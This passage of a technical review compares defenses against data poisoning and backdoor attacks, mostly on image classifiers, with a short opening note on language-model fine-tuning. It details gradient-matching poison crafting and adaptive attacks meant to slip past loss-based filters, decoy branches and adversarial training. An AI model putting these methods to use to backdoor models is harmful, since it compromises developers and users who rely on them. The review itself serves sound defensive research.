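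Other signals may work better than loss. *GradSentry* (2026) examines each example's gradient and reports a clear separation between poisoned and clean data. Anomaly detection did much worse in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), which hid 100 poisons among 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples. Most versions of the filters found none of the poisons, and the best one missed more than half.

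## Anti-Backdoor Learning: when low loss is the warning sign

Anti-Backdoor Learning, the image defense of Li and colleagues, looks for images with a lower loss than clean data, a pattern that some of the language model poisons also showed. It keeps clean images from reaching a low loss, isolates a small number of likely poisons, and uses them to cancel the backdoor. Li and colleagues rejected simply discarding the images with the lowest loss after, say, five epochs, because the loss on poisons drops fast only on average. Some backdoored images still have a high loss at that point, and several strong attacks work with as few as 50 or 100 poisons. Waiting longer doesn't help, since many clean images then have a low loss too.

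### Holding ordinary images near a threshold

For the first 20 of 100 epochs, the training program minimizes a modified loss:

$$\operatorname{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\cdot\ell$$

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss on an image and γ is a threshold of 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.61 for the image's label. The sign is +1 when the loss is above the threshold, and training proceeds as usual. The sign is −1 when the loss is below it, so minimizing the expression raises the loss.

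Suppose the network computes a single score z for each image and gives the image's label the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With a step size of 1, an update raises z by 1 − p when the loss is above 0.5 and lowers it by the same amount when the loss is below 0.5.

| Image | p before | Loss before | Change in z | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, not yet learned | 0.30 | 1.20 | +0.70 | 0.77 |
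| Ordinary, just below the threshold | 0.65 | 0.43 | −0.35 | 0.57 |
| Backdoored, already learned | 0.99 | 0.010 | −0.01 | 0.010 |

The update pushes an ordinary image that has just crossed the threshold straight back over it, but has almost no effect on an image the network already fits nearly perfectly. Ordinary images approach the threshold slowly and stay close to it, while backdoored images can drop so far below it that the update barely moves them. This is only a sketch, because images in a real network share parameters and an update on one image also affects the others.

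Li and colleagues tested the modified loss by poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 with BadNets patches and looking at the 500 images (1%) with the lowest loss after 20 epochs. The modification raised the share of poisons among these images from 26% to 100%. On a 12-class subset of ImageNet, which has larger photographs, the share rose from 21% to 100%.

This also eases the checkpoint problem that made the language model filter so unreliable. Because the loss on clean images stays near the threshold, the gap between clean and poisoned images lasts, and the defender doesn't have to choose the isolation epoch precisely. When Li and colleagues isolated the images after 10, 20, 30 or 40 epochs, the final attack success rate for BadNets stayed between 1% and 4%.

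### Unlearning with 1% of the data

After the isolation step, the program trains normally on the full dataset for 60 epochs, which restores clean accuracy but also teaches the model the backdoor. In the last 20 epochs, it minimizes

$$L(\theta;\hat D_c)-L(\theta;\hat D_b)$$

where D̂_b contains the isolated images and D̂_c all the others. The minus sign means that the program raises the loss on the isolated images by gradient ascent.

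At a 10% poison rate, about 4,500 of the 5,000 poisons are still in D̂_c. Unlearning can work anyway because all the poisons link the same trigger to the same class. Raising the loss on 500 of them weakens that link, which the other 4,500 also depend on. When Li and colleagues removed the 500 images and retrained from scratch, the attack success rate stayed at 100%, but with unlearning it fell to 3%.

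The isolated set therefore has to contain only poisoned images, but it doesn't have to contain all of them. This requirement is much easier to meet than a filter's, but mistakes do more harm, because the model unlearns any clean image that ends up in the set. Isolating up to 20% of the data lowered attack success further but reduced clean accuracy.

### The original results

| Dataset | Attacks | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, defended |
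|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 97.7% | 7.7% | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 5 | 99.4% | 7.3% | 96.8% | 95.3% |
| ImageNet subset | 4 | 99.6% | 6.0% | 85.5% | 86.9% |

Some individual results were weaker than these averages. On CIFAR-10, an attack that uses a combination of ordinary objects as its trigger still succeeded 30% of the time. Dynamic, which gives every image a different trigger, reached 18%, and Blend, which lays a faint pattern over the whole image, reached 16%. Li and colleagues suspect Blend is hard to isolate because clean images can contain similar patterns. Two other attacks somewhat slowed the network's learning of the poisons, but the defense still reduced both success rates to below 0.1%, so a modest delay is not enough to evade it.

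In a stress test, Li and colleagues kept the isolated share of the data at 1% and raised the poison rate to 50%. Attack success ranged from 5% for BadNets to 27% for Blend. At a 70% poison rate, BadNets stayed at 5%, but Blend reached 62% and Dynamic 69%. Li and colleagues remark that nobody should train on such a dataset. The test is demanding for the unlearning step but not for the isolation step, which is harder at low poison rates. At a 1% poison rate, the highest attack success rate was 13%, but 1% is still 500 poisoned examples, many more than some attacks need.

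### Triggers that escape by accident

Later tests found much larger gaps. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, tried several thresholds between 0 and 0.5 for each attack and reported the best result, an advantage that a real defender wouldn't have. On CIFAR-10 with a small network, attack success never exceeded about 10%. WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a barely visible warping of the image, succeeded 4% of the time on that network but 56% on ResNet-18, which is larger.

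On traffic signs with ResNet-18, WaNet and Blend both succeeded more than 97% of the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, Blend reached 99.99%, while the other five attacks stayed below 2%. The same trigger can thus be easy to isolate in one network or dataset and impossible in another. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2023) plots the losses for WaNet under a model trained with Anti-Backdoor Learning and shows that clean and poisoned images overlap.

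The poison rate also matters. *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) tracked the losses of seven attacks on CIFAR-10 that used between 25 and 1,500 poisons each. The network learned some poisons faster than clean images and others more slowly. Images with Narcissus, an optimized trigger that needs only 25 poisons, had a higher loss than clean images for the first ten epochs and a lower loss after that. A faint random-noise pattern was harder to learn than clean images at a low poison rate but easier at a high one. This supports the idea that the amount of poison explains much of Li and colleagues' disagreement with Shen and Sanghavi.

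Alex and colleagues also tested a version of Anti-Backdoor Learning on each attack separately. They had found the unlearning step unstable, so they instead removed the 15% of images with the lowest loss and retrained. The attacks' average success rate was 81%, against 79% without any defense. This is evidence against ranking images by loss at low poison rates, but it doesn't test the full method. The ranking failed badly on an attack that put a small patch in the corner of 500 images. After they removed about 7,500 images and retrained, the patch still worked 92% of the time.

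These attackers wanted triggers that people wouldn't notice, or that needed few poisoned examples. They weren't trying to defeat a defense based on low loss, and the slower learning was a side effect.

### Following the whole loss curve

BaDLoss, the defense that Alex and colleagues propose, makes no assumption about whether the network learns poisons early or late. The defender needs 250 images known to be clean. They train a model for 30% of the usual number of epochs, record the loss of every image after each epoch, and treat the resulting list t as a point in space. The suspicion score of an image x is

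$$s(x)=\sum_{g\in N(x)}\ln\big(\lVert t_x-t_g\rVert_2+\epsilon\big)$$

where N(x) contains the 50 known clean images with the most similar losses, and ε is a tiny number that prevents the logarithm of zero. The defender discards the 40% of images with the highest scores and retrains from scratch.

For example, suppose a clean image has losses of 2.0, 1.2 and 0.6 over three epochs and a poison has 2.6, 1.2 and 0.1. A filter that uses only the second epoch's loss can't distinguish them. Over all three epochs, the Euclidean distance between their losses is 0.78, which may be enough to distinguish them.

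Alex and colleagues also point out that several attackers may poison the same web-scraped dataset. This is a problem for Anti-Backdoor Learning because it isolates a fixed number of images, and those may all carry the trigger that the network learns fastest. Their main experiment put all seven attacks into CIFAR-10 at once, poisoning about 8% of the data in total. Without a defense, the average attack success rate was 81% and clean accuracy was 91.8%. BaDLoss cut average attack success to 8%, but clean accuracy also fell, to 88.4%. The most successful remaining attack, which adds faint stripes and leaves the labels correct, still worked 34% of the time. On the full ImageNet dataset with five attacks, BaDLoss cut average attack success from 89% to 16%, but the stripe attack still worked 46% of the time.

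Many clean images have unusual loss curves, as poisons do, so the defender has to discard a lot of clean data. About 4,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images were poisons, so discarding 20,000 images removes at least 16,000 clean ones. Discarding fewer images didn't work. Average attack success was still 82% when the defender discarded 10% of the images, enough in principle to cover every poison, and 60% when the defender discarded 20%.

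BaDLoss also discarded clean images unevenly on the traffic signs, removing 26% of them in the largest classes and 53% in the smallest. A network sees few examples of a rare sign, so their losses change less regularly during training. Overall accuracy barely reflects this damage because rare classes contribute little to it.

### Splitting the data repeatedly

Gao and colleagues' method, ASD, starts from a trusted set of ten known clean images per class and gradually enlarges it. It trains on the labels in this set and uses all other images without labels, much as DivideMix does. As long as the trusted set stays clean, the model never trains on poisoned labels, so it doesn't learn the trigger and poisoned images keep a high loss. ASD can therefore safely add images with a low loss, whereas Anti-Backdoor Learning treats a low loss as a sign of poisoning.

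After 90 epochs, the images still outside the trusted set are mostly poisons and difficult clean images, and both have a high loss. To separate them, ASD makes a temporary copy of the model and trains it on all the labels for one epoch. The loss drops sharply on the poisons but only a little on the difficult clean images. ASD adds the images with the smallest drop to the trusted set and discards the copy. It uses fast learning as a warning sign only at this late stage, when the copy already classifies most ordinary images correctly and a trigger is one of the few easy things left to learn.

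HARVEY, the method of Zhao and Wressnegger, needs no clean images. It trains a model to learn the backdoor as well as possible and little else. After 20 epochs of normal training, the defender takes the half of the data with the lowest loss as the suspicious set, trains a new model on it, and makes this model unlearn the other half. The new model then splits the full dataset again, and the process repeats for 20 rounds. In each round, the suspicious set contains a larger share of poisons, which strengthens the backdoor and makes the next split cleaner. By the last round, the set also contains many clean images from the attacker's target class, so the defender uses the model from the first round to pick them out. The final model trains only on the images that HARVEY classifies as clean.

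HARVEY scores each image with the reverse cross-entropy C(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives the image's label and C is a constant. It treats an image as suspicious when this loss is below C/2, which means p is above one half. Zhao and Wressnegger report that this loss separates poisons better than ordinary cross-entropy, but both losses fall as p rises, so they rank the images in the same order and only the cutoff differs. Their comparison used a cross-entropy cutoff of 5.0, which makes an image suspicious whenever p exceeds 0.7%. That alone could explain why the cross-entropy version discarded too much clean data.

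HARVEY did much better than Anti-Backdoor Learning. It kept the success rates of all six attacks below 2% on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet, with accuracy close to that of undefended training. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it caught 99.7% of the poisons on average, but about a third of the images it discarded were clean. It took 0.95 hours, compared with 0.52 hours for normal training. Most of these tests used a 10% poison rate, at which poisons are fairly easy to learn.

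### A decoy branch for the backdoor

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, exploit how quickly networks learn backdoors, without sorting the data. They add a small branch that runs beside the main network, from the input to the final classifier. For a small network on CIFAR-10, the branch has only two convolutional layers. Early in training, the branch learns triggers faster than the main network but is worse at recognizing ordinary images. The defender trains both together and then deletes the branch, hoping to remove the backdoor with it.

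Without further constraints, the main network would eventually learn the trigger too. The training loss therefore penalizes similar internal features and matching predictions between the main network and the branch. It also pushes each part away from what the other learned in the previous epoch and encourages the branch to keep what it has learned. For each image, the combined prediction gives more weight to the less certain part, so that the main network can still learn clean images that the branch learned first.

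Zhu and colleagues compared their defense with ten others. The table gives attack success rates for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under four of the ten attacks, and the averages over all ten attacks. PIPD is a 2024 defense that progressively isolates poisoned data.

| Defense | BadNets | WaNet | Dynamic | Narcissus | Average attack success | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 99.4% | 94.5% | 94.5% |
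| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 0.7% | 19.9% | 94.2% | 41.7% | 28.2% | 83.7% |
| ASD | 1.1% | 2.4% | 6.9% | 92.2% | 20.5% | 91.3% |
| PIPD | 0.6% | 2.8% | 8.0% | 16.3% | 5.3% | 91.3% |
| Decoy branch | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 93.4% |

The decoy branch looks excellent in this comparison, but its designers ran the tests, and older defenses can do worse when other people run them. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10 with the same type of small network, Anti-Backdoor Learning reached 88.4% accuracy in its own designers' tests and 70.4% in the decoy branch designers' tests.

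The defense also depends heavily on the size of the branch. With a two-layer branch on the small network, WaNet succeeded 1.3% of the time and Dynamic 1.1%. With one layer, they succeeded 82% and 86% of the time, and with three layers, 80% and 65%. Removing a component that focuses the branch on parts of the image was just as harmful. BadNets stayed at 0% in every version. Zhu and colleagues explain that a weak branch can't capture a complicated trigger, while a strong one becomes so confident that the weighting sends the poisons to the main network. They suggest adjusting the branch when a new attack appears, but a defender who doesn't know about the attack can't tell that the size is wrong.

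### Attacks designed to escape

Li and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work. Alex and colleagues describe one against BaDLoss without testing it. An attacker could train a substitute model and adjust the trigger until the poisons' losses follow those of clean images at every epoch. Alex and colleagues consider this impractical because it takes many training runs, but that is a weak obstacle on small datasets. Zhao and Wressnegger measured half an hour per run on CIFAR-10, so 20 runs would take about ten hours on one graphics card. The attacker may not need to optimize the trigger at all. The random-noise pattern was learned slowly at a low poison rate and quickly at a higher one, so some rate in between might make its losses look ordinary. Alex and colleagues acknowledge that BaDLoss may perform poorly in this case.

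Zhao and Wressnegger tested an adaptive attack on HARVEY. The attacker replaced some clean images with copies of a single airplane photograph, which a network learns very quickly, hoping that HARVEY would isolate the copies instead of the poisons. HARVEY isolated both, and attack success never exceeded 2.6%. Because HARVEY doesn't isolate a fixed number of images, the copies couldn't displace the poisons. The same attack might work better against Anti-Backdoor Learning on CIFAR-10, where 500 quickly learned copies could fill the isolated set.

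The copies did not make the poisons themselves harder to learn, so the test did not challenge HARVEY's main assumption. The method depends on most poisons falling into the low-loss half after 20 epochs. If an attacker could keep them in the high-loss half, the first model would unlearn the backdoor and learn clean images, and later rounds might make this mistake worse.

Zhu and colleagues came closer to testing the central assumption of their own defense. Their attacker knew the clean data and the network's architecture and trained a copy of the network with its decoy branch. While the copy trained, the attacker repeatedly changed each poison, by at most 8/255 per pixel, to raise the branch's loss on it. This suppressed fast learning on the attacker's copy, as intended. The backdoor succeeded only 55.59% of the time in the branch but 99.84% in the main network. But when the defender trained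 a new network on these poisons, its decoy branch still learned them early, and the backdoor succeeded only 0.01% of the time in the main network.

Two other attacks also failed. One made the copy uncertain about the poisons, to slow learning in general, and the defense reduced its success rate from 99.99% to 0%. The other made the poisons' internal features resemble those of clean images, and its success rate fell from 80.84% to 1.90%.

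Zhu and colleagues conclude that the optimized triggers don't transfer well to a network with different starting parameters. This is plausible, but the result may be due more to weaknesses in the attacks than to the strength of the defense. The attacker used a single copy, not several with different starting parameters, and trained it for only ten epochs, while the defender trained for 200. The copy's main network reached 81% clean accuracy, against 94% for the defended one. The attacker also left out the extra loss terms that hold the backdoor in the branch, so it optimized the triggers for a different training procedure from the defender's.

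The attacker may also have used little of the 8/255 budget for changing the images. The update as printed moves a poisoned image by 0.001 times the gradient at each step, three steps at a time, and gradients for individual pixels are usually tiny.

There is also no result for the same poisons on a new network trained without the defense. If the backdoor had failed there as well, its failure could not be attributed to the decoy branch. The high success rates before the defense seem to have been measured on the attacker's own copies of the network, whose training had shaped the triggers.

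The experiments on branch size may point to a more promising attack. WaNet and Dynamic got past the defense when the branch had one layer too many or too few, though neither was designed to do so. The attacker in these tests knows the architecture and can use a published rule to work out the branch size from it. They could therefore run the full defense against many complicated triggers and keep one that the standard branch fails to capture.

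## Gradient matching adapted to the defender's training method

The adaptive attack on the decoy branch may have failed because the attacker's copy of the network trained differently from the defender's. Gradient matching, a common way to craft targeted poisons, has the same weakness because it also relies on a surrogate model. But several attackers using gradient matching have copied the defender's training method, and their experiments show how much protection each defense still gave.

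### Imitating a mislabeled image

Suppose an attacker wants a model to classify one particular photograph of an otter as a Labrador. The simplest way is to add that photograph to the training data with the label "Labrador", but anyone checking the labels would notice. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl et al., 2020) describes an attack that instead makes small changes to real photographs of Labradors, so that training on them changes the model much as the mislabeled otter would have. The labels stay correct, and no pixel changes by more than a fixed limit ε.

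A training step moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, so the attacker compares gradients. Write x_t for the target image, y_adv for the label the attacker wants, and δ_i for the change to the i-th of P poisons. The attacker solves

$$\min_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\ 1-\cos\!\Big(\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta;x_t,y_{\text{adv}}),\ \sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta;x_i+\delta_i,y_i)\Big)$$

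The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The attacker adds up the poisons' gradients before comparing them with the target's, so no single poison's gradient has to match. If the mislabeled target has the gradient (3, 4) and two poisons have the gradients (4, 0) and (0, 2), the poisons' separate cosines with the target are 0.6 and 0.8, but their sum, (4, 2), has a cosine of 0.89.

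The cosine similarity does not depend on the gradients' lengths, which vary too much during training for the attacker to match. When Geiping and colleagues tried to match length as well as direction, attack success on CIFAR-10 fell from 91% to 61%.

The attacker trains one surrogate on clean data, freezes it, and adjusts the poisons for 250 steps. This avoids the full training runs that make the two-level problem so compute-intensive. An earlier attack, MetaPoison, simulates a few training steps on 24 surrogates at different stages of training, which Geiping and colleagues estimate takes as much compute as about 8,900 epochs of normal training. Once the surrogate is trained, gradient matching takes about as much compute as one epoch.

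A short calculation shows why the shortcut can work. Let g be the gradient of the victim's training loss, L_adv the loss on the target with the attacker's label, and γ the angle between g and the gradient of L_adv. A small training step of size α then gives

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta-\alpha g)\ \approx\ L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)-\alpha\,\|g\|\,\|\nabla L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)\|\cos\gamma$$

As long as cos γ is positive, the victim's ordinary training also lowers the attacker's loss. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the cosine stays above a positive constant and the steps are small enough, training approaches a point where the gradient of L_adv is zero, so the attacker has solved the original problem, at least locally.

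That condition is hard to meet because the attacker aligns the gradients at one set of parameters, while the victim passes through thousands of others and about 99% of the victim's images are clean. Geiping and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the gradients during training and found that it stayed positive on a poisoned dataset but not on a clean one. With 500 poisons (1% of CIFAR-10) and a perturbation budget of 16/255, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time against ResNet-18.

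### Little for a loss filter to find

These poisons have correct labels and look almost like the originals, so a model should fit them about as well as other images. Their loss can't be exactly zero, because an example the model fits perfectly has no gradient and so no influence, but many weak influences can add up. With cross-entropy, an example pushes up the score of its label in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that label. A mislabeled otter image with p = 0.02 has a loss of 3.9 and a push of 0.98. A poison with p = 0.99 has a loss and a push of only about 0.01 each, but 500 such poisons pushing in the same direction would have about five times the effect of the otter image. Real poisons align only partly, so their advantage is smaller.

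Geiping and colleagues tested a filter that finds outliers in the network's internal features, rather than a loss filter. Of the 5,000 images in one class, 2,000 were poisons. When the filter discarded 500 images, it removed 248 poisons on average, compared with 200 for discarding images at random.

Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, tested Anti-Backdoor Learning, a loss-based defense, against a backdoor version of gradient matching with 50 poisons in CIFAR-10. The defense reduced attack success from 48% to 28% and clean accuracy from 92.2% to 90.0%. They had tuned it to preserve accuracy, so a stricter setting might stop more attacks. However, the attacker did nothing to keep the poisons out of the low-loss set.

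### Copying the victim's data augmentation

Most image training programs use data augmentation, which randomly shifts, crops and flips the images to improve the model's accuracy. The success rate of the simplest version of gradient matching fell from 100% to 32.5% when the victim used augmentation and the attacker did not account for it.

The attacker can adapt by applying the same kinds of random changes to the poisons at every crafting step and backpropagating through them to adjust the original pixels. This raised the attack's success rate to 91.25%. A developer who had tested only the unadapted attack would have concluded that augmentation stops two-thirds of these attacks, but it stops fewer than one in ten once the attacker adapts.

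The attacker doesn't need to know exactly which images the victim will train on. On ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues trained the surrogate on a random half of the data and the victim on another random half, and the attack still succeeded in four of five cases.

### Differentially private training

Differentially private training limits how much any one example can change the model. People developed it to keep models from revealing their training data, but the same limit should also weaken poisons. At each step, the program computes

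$$\tilde g=\frac1B\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\,\min\!\big(1,\tfrac{C}{\|g_i\|}\big)+z\Big),\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)$$

where g_i is the gradient of one of the B examples in the batch. The program shortens any gradient longer than C, which is called clipping, and adds random noise z to hide what remains of each example's influence.

Under the simplest form of the privacy guarantee, changing one training example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^η, where a smaller η means more privacy. For k poisons, the factor becomes e^(kη). With η = 0.01, which is very strict, one poison can multiply the attacker's chance of success by at most about 1.01, but for 500 poisons the limit is about 148. A limit that high guarantees almost no protection, so only experiments can show whether the defense helps.

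The gradient matching experiments used a weaker version, in which Geiping and colleagues clipped the average gradient of each batch instead of each example's gradient. *DP-InstaHide* (2021) does the same, explaining that ResNet-18 uses batch normalization, which mixes information between the images in a batch. Clipping the average doesn't limit any example's share of it, so an image that contributes half of the gradient before clipping still contributes half afterwards.

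Any protection therefore came mainly from the noise. Geiping and colleagues kept the clipping fixed and varied only the noise, citing *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020), which found that noise is the main factor. Adding enough noise to bring attack success below 15% reduced clean accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. They also tried a simple adaptive attack, which they considered a good baseline against this defense. The attacker knows the noise level and, while crafting the poisons, clips their gradient in the same way and adds fresh noise to it.

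Clipping each example's gradient separately might protect better. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) found that clipping greatly weakened an ordinary backdoor attack even without noise, because such attacks rely on poisons with large gradients. The paper's attack designed to withstand clipping instead makes the poisons' gradients easy to distinguish from those of clean data. Gradient matching may need less adapting, since its objective already ignores gradient length and well-fitted poisons have short gradients that clipping would not change. However, none of these experiments tested it against per-example clipping.

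Stronger poisons make the trade-off worse. Souri and colleagues use an image generator to produce pictures whose gradients already nearly match the target's, then apply gradient matching to them and keep the best. With 50 poisons in CIFAR-10, this attack succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 20% for the original attack. It still succeeded 50% of the time against private training tuned to keep clean accuracy at 91.3%.

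### Training against simulated poisons

In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) turned the attack into a defense called adversarial poisoning training. In each batch, the training program randomly picks about three-quarters of the images to act as poisons and uses the rest as targets. It chooses a wrong label for the targets and perturbs the poisons with five steps of gradient matching against the current model. Then it trains on the whole batch with the correct labels, so the model practices classifying the targets correctly while the poisons push it toward the wrong label.

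An attacker who ignores this defense does badly, but Geiping and colleagues point out that the same would be true of most changes to the training procedure. Their adaptive attacker therefore trains the surrogate with the victim's exact defense and hyperparameters, then uses it to craft the poisons. If the victim starts from a pretrained model, the attacker has the defended pretrained model itself. Geiping and colleagues also tried simulating the defense's perturbations while crafting the poisons, but this made the poisons too hard to optimize and weakened the attack.

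The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. Bullseye Polytope surrounds the target with poisons in the network's feature space, so that the classifier assigns the target to the poisons' class. The hidden-trigger backdoor uses poisons whose features resemble those of images with the trigger, although the trigger never appears in the training data.

| Attack | What the victim trains | Undefended | Defender simulates the same attack | Defender simulates gradient matching |
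|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Whole network, from scratch | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaPoison | Whole network, from scratch | 69.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Bullseye Polytope | All layers of a pretrained network | 80% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer only | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Last layer only | 55.6% | 24.8% | 3.3% |

According to the text accompanying the original table, the labels of its last two columns, "same attack" and "strongest attack", refer to the attack the defender simulates during training, not the attack on the finished model. In a shorter workshop version, Geiping and colleagues gave only one defended result per attack, and for the attacks in both versions these results match the "same attack" column. Simulating gradient matching protected better than simulating the actual attack when the victim retrained only the last layer, but slightly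 worse when it retrained all layers.

When the victim trained from scratch, the defense reduced clean accuracy from 92.0% to 88.3%, so the model made almost 50% more mistakes. Training time rose from 16 minutes to more than four hours. In the hidden-trigger test, accuracy rose slightly.

### How much zero successes in 20 trials can show

Most of these figures come from 20 trials, each with a different target and a newly trained model. An attack that never succeeds in 20 trials could still have a true success rate of up to about 14% (the one-sided 95% limit). The 8.3% for Bullseye Polytope can't come from 20 trials. It corresponds to one success in 12, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 34%. Geiping and colleagues also reused the same 20 random settings, so the zeros in different experiments aren't independent.

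An average over random targets can also hide large differences between them. Xu and colleagues ran gradient matching against undefended models on 900 combinations of an airplane image and a wrong label, with eight runs each. The average success rate was 79%, but the attack always worked for 59% of the combinations and worked less than 40% of the time for 17%. The easiest targets tend to be images that the model classifies inconsistently during clean training. If a defense leaves a few such images exposed, a test on 20 random targets could easily miss them, but an attacker who can choose targets would look for them. Small tests remain common, and *SAGE* (2026) uses 20 trials per setting.

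The drop from 90% to zero is too large to be chance, so the defense clearly stopped the attack that Geiping and colleagues ran, but it might not stop a better one. They tried one main adaptation, retraining the surrogate, and crafted the poisons from a single random starting point, whereas the 2020 experiments used eight. Crafting took about five minutes, compared with four hours to train the defended surrogate, so an attacker could spend far longer on crafting. An attacker could also train several defended surrogates and optimize the poisons against all of them.

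The failed attempt to simulate the defense during crafting is also hard to interpret, because effective poisons may exist that the attacker's search failed to find. The MetaPoison result is even weaker evidence about an informed attacker, because Geiping and colleagues downloaded ready-made poisons for that test and did not adapt them.

Adding more poisons also weakens the protection. Geiping and colleagues raised the number from 500 to 5,000, which is every image in the poisoned class. Attack success grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of poisons but stayed below the undefended rate. An attacker who wants to misclassify one image will rarely control 5,000 training images, but the zero in the table applies only to 500 poisons.

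The defense did worst against Convex Polytope, an earlier attack related to Bullseye Polytope. In a transfer setting chosen so that Convex Polytope would work, the defense reduced the attack's success rate only from 90% to 40%.

Tests with visible triggers suggest that the defender has to simulate something similar to the real attack. The attacker in these tests put a small patch on 5% of the training images. When the defender trained with random noise patches, the attack's success rate fell from 70% to 30% for a noise trigger, but only from 80% to 66% for a small logo. Training with patches cut from other training images reduced both rates to about 26%.

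No later published attack appears to be designed against adversarial poisoning training. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024), which proposes cleaning the training images with an image generator, concludes that current clean-label attacks don't make full use of a 16/255 budget. If so, there is room for stronger attacks on adversarial poisoning training too.

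### Comparison with private and adversarial training

Geiping and colleagues compared the defenses most fully against the Bullseye Polytope attack, with 1% of the data poisoned and a victim that retrains only the last layer. This setting is hard for defenses that change the training procedure, because they can affect only that layer.

| Defense | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92.0% |
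| Private training, noise 0.001 | 100% | 91.3% |
| Private training, noise 0.01 | 85% | 69.8% |
| Adversarial training, 8/255 | 5% | 77.8% |
| Adversarial training, 16/255 | 5% | 59.0% |
| Adversarial poisoning, half of each batch | 70% | 89.8% |
| Adversarial poisoning, three-quarters of each batch | 10% | 88.6% |
| Spectral signatures (a filter) | 0% | 92.1% |

Adversarial poisoning kept about 11 points more accuracy than adversarial training at 8/255 and stopped nearly as many attacks. Private training was the worst choice, since it lost 22 points of accuracy and still let most attacks through. When the victim trained from scratch against gradient matching, adversarial poisoning again gave a better trade-off between accuracy and protection than the other two defenses.

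The filter had the best result in the table. It removes images whose features stand out along one direction, and Bullseye Polytope makes its poisons easy to find by placing many of them close together around the target. Geiping and colleagues also gave the filter the exact number of poisons. They note that an attacker can craft poisons to minimize a filter's anomaly score, but they report no such attack on this filter, so its 0% is weak evidence of how it would perform against an informed attacker.

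Some of the protection carries over to people who don't use the defense themselves. The Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded 20% of the time when a victim took a network pretrained with adversarial poisoning and retrained its last layer normally on poisoned data.

### Targeted attacks on adversarially trained models

In *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023) adapted gradient matching to ordinary adversarial training. Their attacker knows the defender's perturbation budget ε₀ but not the network's architecture or starting parameters. The attacker adversarially trains a surrogate model on clean data, then uses that model to craft the poisons.

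A robust surrogate isn't enough on its own, because the defender doesn't train on the poisons directly. The training program first moves each one to the nearby image with the highest loss, which can spoil the match. Zhang and colleagues therefore craft poisons that already have a high loss, so that the program has less reason to move them. With θ_r for the robust surrogate's parameters, they minimize

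$$1-\cos\!\big(\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta_r;x_t,y_{\text{adv}}),\ \nabla_\theta\ell(\theta_r;x+\delta,y)\big)-\lambda\,\ell(\theta_r;x+\delta,y)$$

averaged over the poisons, where λ is a small weight, 0.01 on CIFAR-10. The last term rewards a high loss, which is the opposite of what an attacker needs to pass a high-loss filter. A defender might therefore gain something by combining adversarial training with such a filter, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure how far the poisons' loss stands out.

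They state that the attacker's budget ε must exceed the defender's budget ε₀ to change the prediction for the unmodified target. If the attacker moves an image by less than ε₀, the original image still lies inside the region that adversarial training searches, so the model has to fit it too. This makes the claim plausible but doesn't prove it, since the target isn't in the training data. For slightly perturbed copies of the target, they argue that any budget above zero could work. They tested only budgets from 4/255 to 16/255 against a defender who used 2/255, so their experiments don't test either claim at budgets below the defender's.

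The next table compares both kinds of poison on CIFAR-10, with ResNet-18, 4% poison and an attacker's budget of 16/255.

| Poisons crafted for | Victim trains normally | Victim uses adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 95% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 40% | 62.5% |

The original attack was ineffective against even mild adversarial training, and the adapted attack restored about two-thirds of its success. But the adapted poisons did much worse against normal training, so the attacker has to guess the defender's training method correctly. On Tiny ImageNet, with 0.5% of the data poisoned, the adapted attack succeeded 97.5% of the time and the original 32.5%.

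Success also depended on the victim's architecture. Poisons crafted on ResNet-18 never changed the prediction for the unmodified target when the victim used a different image network, VGG-11. They worked on slightly perturbed copies of the target in 10% of CIFAR-10 trials and 80% of Tiny ImageNet trials.

The attacker had a large advantage in these experiments, with a budget eight times the defender's and 2,000 poisons on CIFAR-10. The attack did not always work on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Zhang and colleagues did not test it against defenders with larger budgets. In the tests by Geiping and colleagues, adversarial training at 8/255 held Bullseye Polytope to 5%, but it lowered accuracy by 14 points, which few developers would accept.

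Training time also mattered a great deal. Zhang and colleagues took one dataset with only 1% poison and adversarially trained eight models on it for each of three training lengths. The attack never succeeded after 40 epochs, succeeded 62.5% of the time after 60, and succeeded every time after 80. In the longer runs, robust accuracy had peaked and begun to fall, a sign that the models were overfitting. Stopping at the peak may therefore protect against some of these poisons without a trade-off, although this experiment covered only one target.

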